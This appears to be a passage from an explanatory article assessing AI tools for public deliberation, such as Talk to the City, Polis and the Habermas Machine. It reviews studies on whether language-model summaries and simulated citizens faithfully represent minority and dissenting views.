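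The assembly's most likely contribution was political. Legislators had been asking whether the public supported moda's efforts to hold platforms to account, and Tang could answer with survey figures above 85%, which may have helped the law pass quickly. But the survey covered invited participants, and human facilitators could also have produced the figures, at greater expense.

Tang, citing official sources, says deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. That would be an impressive result for the law and its enforcement, which Tang says included fines of nearly NT$20 million for Facebook. But we can't tell from the drop whether parliament would have passed a different law without the assembly.

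### Tokyo and Bowling Green

In Japan, Talk to the City spread through volunteers and an election campaign. In May 2024 the developer nishio used it to analyse public comments on AI and copyright that the Agency for Cultural Affairs had collected. That summer Takahiro Anno, a software engineer and novelist, used it in his campaign for governor of Tokyo to sort online reactions and revise his manifesto. He came fifth with about 154,000 votes, a good result for a newcomer. But using AI to listen to voters also brought him publicity, so his vote share can't show whether it improved his policies.

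Japanese developers later built Kouchou AI for political parties and local governments, reusing some of Talk to the City's code. Anno won a seat in the upper house in 2025 as leader of a new party, Team Mirai. In July 2026, Tang spoke at a Tokyo workshop on making deliberation tools work together, according to archive.tw (2026).

In 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, held a Polis conversation to help plan its next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes. That was about four times as many people as in the town's 2018 conversation, which the Polis team used to test Claude. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then used its Sensemaker software, which uses a language model to sort the statements into topics and summarise where voters agree and disagree. Readers could check a claim of broad agreement against the votes, as they can with any Polis conversation.

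### The missing comparison

Tang told the British visitors that the government judged its consultations mainly by whether civil servants considered the process safe enough to repeat and how quickly participants saw a result. The March assembly did well on both measures. By Tang's estimate, the platform cost only a couple of thousand US dollars, and it saved on train tickets. Consultations like these can reach many people cheaply, and in the AI Assembly the software may have found themes the organisers had not planned for. But a process could do well on both of Tang's measures even if its summary misrepresented what people said.

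These cases also can't show what officials would have learned without the software. Hou planned to find out after the 2023 workshops by having the facilitators write one report and Talk to the City generate another from the same discussions, then inviting participants back to comment on both. Turan and McKenzie's account of the workshops, published in June 2024, doesn't include a result from that comparison.

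## Independent experiments and the dispute over faithful summaries

Researchers outside both teams have since run the kind of controlled tests Hou's comparison would have provided. They tested language models in general rather than Talk to the City, so their results apply to the tool only as far as it works in a similar way.

### Who gets represented

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, wrote 750 summaries of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view on one question, read a summary, and rated how well it represented that view. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether it would suit a policymaker. None of these raters had contributed to the opinions being summarized, so a low rating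 could mean that the model had left out the rater's view or that no contributor had expressed it.

The researchers then trained a small model to imitate the ratings and used it to score 18 language models from 0 to 1. GPT-5 Mini scored highest at 0.62, and the weakest model scored 0.55. This is roughly the difference between 4 and 3.4 on the raters' five-point scale, so the choice of model mattered less than one might expect. Scores rose with the number of opinions a model had to summarise, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

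For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes life, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked people whether their view differed from most Americans'. All the models were worse at representing people who said yes than at representing everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs, or about two thirds of a point on the five-point scale, and was about 0.02 on AI.

The researchers also used software to find opinions unlike the others. One person liked tariffs because they restart conversations about race, and another used AI to help brew kombucha. The average gap for people with such opinions was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, while randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost none. But fewer than 10% of the people in the two kinds of minority belonged to both. Many people who feel alone in their views hold common ones, and many others don't know that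 their views are rare. A consultation that asks minorities to come forward and check the summary would therefore probably miss many of the people it left out.

The weak point is the scoring model, because all the results on minorities depend on it and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings. The best general-purpose model in the comparison did worse, at about 0.20. If the scoring model misses unusual opinions in a summary more often than common ones, it would produce the same gap even if the summaries were fair.

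Using a different method, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) also found that models leave people out. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, they had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. They then asked another model to reconstruct each speaker's position from the summary alone, and measured how closely the result matched the original speech. Two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small open models did better with late speakers and omitted many from the middle of the debate. GPT-5 showed little of this pattern. Speakers of languages other than English and parties right of centre were also represented less accurately, mainly because the summaries omitted them rather than misquoted them.

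Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not fix the problem with speaking order. Summarising each speech separately, then combining the results by theme, helped. Talk to the City extracts claims from one answer at a time, so it may avoid most of this problem, except when it writes its topic list.

### The Habermas Machine

Much of the optimism about AI and deliberation comes from an earlier experiment with the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas that writes statements of common ground. Google DeepMind researchers published the results in 2024. The system's makers describe how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

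Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system uses those rankings to simulate an election. Participants then rank the leading statements themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, and the participants vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

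*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The lead is modest, and the mediators were people playing that role in an experiment, but the AI took seconds rather than minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues write that they trained the system on a convenience sample of 2,110 people in the UK and later repeated the findings with a demographically representative sample.

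The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to how many people held them. The statements revised after the critiques gave minority views more weight than that. The summary studies found the opposite, and the critiques are a likely reason for the difference, since dissenters could read the draft and object.

This doesn't show that Talk to the City works, because the Habermas Machine writes one statement for a group to endorse, while Talk to the City is supposed to report everything people said, including what they would never agree on. A statement can win endorsement by leaving out the dispute. Tessler and colleagues warn that in much larger groups their method might produce short, bland statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that a machine that optimises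 for it therefore has the wrong goal.

### Minority views and harsh language

Turan and McKenzie worried that models trained to be inoffensive would soften what people said. The experiments above mostly measured omission. Raters in the 2025 study also gave marks for neutral language, so a summary that made an angry complaint polite might have scored higher on that measure.

Rewording can also hurt the people it is meant to help. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) put 96 Koreans into groups of three senior members and one junior. In some groups, an AI paraphrased the junior's privately submitted views and posted them under its own name. Juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied, partly because the seniors discounted messages from a machine. Some supporters see rewording as a benefit. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*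 (2026) suggests that models could turn personal stories into structured arguments, because deliberative forums often favour formal reasoning. In the Michigan report, a similar rewording turned what the woman said about the abandoned house into a call for better access to housing.

The usual reply is to link every claim to a quotation. Invented quotations now seem to be a small problem, since Bertaglia and colleagues matched 99.1% of their quotations to the source text. But a link can only lead to comments that the software selected. Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, tested a tool that summarises what residents say at city council meetings and links each statement to a recording. It retrieves ten comments per topic, from collections of 647 in Ann Arbor and 1,292 in Seattle. After 72 residents used it, the share who felt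 that local government heard their own voice rose from 28% to 46%. They had only read other people's comments, so feeling heard is poor evidence that a summary is faithful.

Participants can also review the summary, as they did in Michigan. Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute tried this on a larger scale in September 2025, when they asked over 2,400 Americans what freedom and equality meant to them. *Visualizing "We the People"* (2026) reports that the conversation ended with a validation round and produced 26 summary statements, most with over 80% agreement. This suggests that people accept the statements, but it can't show what the statements leave out. Freedom and equality are also easy to agree on in general terms.

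A third reply is to check the summary against every comment, as the Polis team proposed, or to build such a check into the writing. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) give each participant an equal share of the report's word limit, so a view held by nine people out of ten gets 90% of the words. They tested this on comments from 41 people in a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, with 164 words to share, or four words each. GPT-4o estimated participants' average satisfaction at 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 when GPT-4o was just given the comments and asked for a proportional summary. However, two ways of asking GPT-4o for such estimates agreed rather poorly.

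*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares methods for choosing a representative set of participants' own comments, which avoids rewording them. This keeps the harsh language but still needs a rule for which comments to choose, and that rule is partly a question of values. For example, four words may be too few for the only resident who knows that a bridge is unsafe, even if giving each person an equal share sounds fair.

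### Who frames the report

Critics object that organisers can frame a Talk to the City report by controlling the prompts and topics, while the software makes the report look impartial. The experiments support part of this objection. In the parliamentary study, dividing up the task differently changed which speakers the same model represented well, and few readers of a summary would think to ask how the task was divided.

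Supporters reply that the code is open, and that organisers can publish the data so that anyone can produce a rival report. This is a better safeguard than most human-written reports offer, because nobody can rerun the process by which a person wrote a summary. Bertaglia and colleagues go further. Their model produced 1,458 topic labels of its own, too many to use, and their dashboard shows the labels before and after merging so that analysts can see what changed.

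But someone has to make the effort, and the data must be safe to publish, which interviews with former prisoners may not be. Organisers could more easily run the analysis several times with different settings and report which findings stay the same. A minister reading the results ought to know if a topic appears at the top of the page only when the organiser suggested it as a theme.

### Summarising is not deliberating

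People who only submit text never have to answer each other. The developers of Talk to the City accept this, so the objection is mainly to how organisers use the tool.

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, written for DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies. These assemblies bring together randomly selected people to weigh evidence and make recommendations. The authors think that assemblies also train citizens in skills such as listening and reaching a shared judgement, and that these skills weaken without practice. Sorting a discussion into themes is part of that training, so if a model does it and presents the result as "what you said", participants lose some of the work that made the conclusions theirs. One facilitator called the sorting "the heart of the process". Chwalisz and colleagues also doubt that using the Habermas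 Machine counts as deliberation, because its participants never meet.

Chwalisz and colleagues don't reject summaries, though. They approve of how a citizens' assembly of 40 people in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, used them, because the group continued working on the summary. The assembly deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, participants received AI summaries in their own language, which facilitators had reviewed, as a common starting point for revision.

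Their evidence for lost skills is weaker. They cite a 2026 experiment in which people who used AI for ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse once they had to work without it. It is still a guess that citizens would similarly lose the ability to deliberate. Practitioners' reports that participants lose energy when AI does the sorting are more directly relevant, but these practitioners facilitate for a living, which may bias their reports.

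Small discussion groups can also lack opposing views. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) matched people into 391 groups of three for text discussions of policy. Among the groups discussing federal funding for public broadcasting, 52.8% had nobody with an opposing view. A report on a large consultation could at least have shown those people what the other side thinks.

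### Simulated citizens

An official may question the need to ask people for their votes if a model can predict them. In 2023, the Polis team rejected using its own predictions to replace people's votes, but the idea persists. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, since participants in every other system must still find time to read, write and come back.

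The best evidence in favour comes from predictions based on a person's own choices. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), volunteers in Brazil chose between pairs of proposals from the two main presidential candidates of 2022. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted others more accurately than a rule that everyone always backs their own side's candidate, though that rule is easy to beat. More usefully, adding the models' predictions to a random sample of participants gave a better estimate of what the whole group wanted than the sample alone. The study used old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and current ones might do better.

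Simulation from demographic profiles works much worse, even with recent models. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Sol answer eight policy questions from national surveys as each of 640 Korean personas. Its answers for demographic groups were off by 29 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group more supportive than another, the personas got the direction right 49 times, which is no better than chance.

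The researchers then simulated the 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from the records of actual respondents and ran the simulation with six models. The table shows what share of those who took a side wanted to resume construction.

| Stage | Real panel | Simulated panels (six models) |
|---|---|---|
| Before receiving information | 57.0% | 29–89% |
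| After studying the arguments | 59.3% | 34–63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31–49% |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel recommended resuming it. This happened even though the models could state the real outcome when asked directly. The discussions looked convincing, with agents responding to each other and changing their positions. But the final split between halting and resuming was similar when the agents couldn't see what the others had written, so most of the apparent persuasion had little to do with the discussion.

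Simulated comments also rarely draw on experience. US agencies must invite public comments on proposed rules, and *DOCKET* (2026) compared real comments with ones that models wrote. About 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of people's. Only 0.8% of the models' claims drew on experience. An agency that relied on simulated comments would therefore learn little beyond what its own lawyers could tell it.

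A narrower use of AI personas, to raise arguments a group might miss, looks more defensible. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested personas of people who were not in the room with a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Participants said the personas raised points they had not considered, though some were too general. Jang and colleagues also see more promise in using agents to find arguments than to estimate opinion. Chwalisz and colleagues object even to this use if it replaces testimony, citing the effect of women's own accounts on Ireland's assembly on abortion. Both positions allow an organiser to invite people whom a persona suggests.

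### Participation, deliberation and equality

The strongest case for these tools is that they address a problem described by the political scientist James Fishkin. Democratic processes aim for mass participation, careful deliberation and an equal voice for everyone, but efforts to achieve any two of these tend to sacrifice the third. An election gives everyone an equal vote without requiring much thought. A deliberative poll combines equality with careful discussion, but only for a few hundred people. Open online forums allow both discussion and mass participation, but the loudest users dominate.

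Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could loosen this constraint. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. A system like theirs would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among all of them. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. This is still a proposal, and a minority view could be dropped at any of the three levels. If each level kept an unusual point 80% of the time, only about half of such points would reach the final statement.

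Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that software can help people reflect, and can summarise what they write and moderate their discussions, at little extra cost per person. Citizens' assemblies, by contrast, typically have 50 to 200 members, and public hearings favour people who have free time and confidence. The three authors insist that AI should not draw conclusions for participants, and acknowledge that summaries often under-represent minorities. Their argument is persuasive if officials would otherwise never read public comments properly, but much weaker if the government would otherwise have held an assembly.

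Tang's position is closer to the critics' than it might seem. Tang has said that AI "only facilitates", and Chwalisz and colleagues thank Tang for feedback on their drafts, listing DemocracyNext as one of Tang's affiliations. None of them wants a model to decide policy, but they disagree about whether summarising a discussion is clerical work or part of the deliberation itself.

Researchers could settle several of the disputes by measuring how often summaries omit minority views, whether participants catch the omissions when they review the summaries, and whether people deliberate less well after software has sorted their ideas for them. But experiments can't show whether a rare view deserves only its proportional share of a report, or whether a consultation is democratic if its participants never meet. Even if a future model represented everyone perfectly, Chwalisz and colleagues would still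 want citizens to do much of the sorting themselves.
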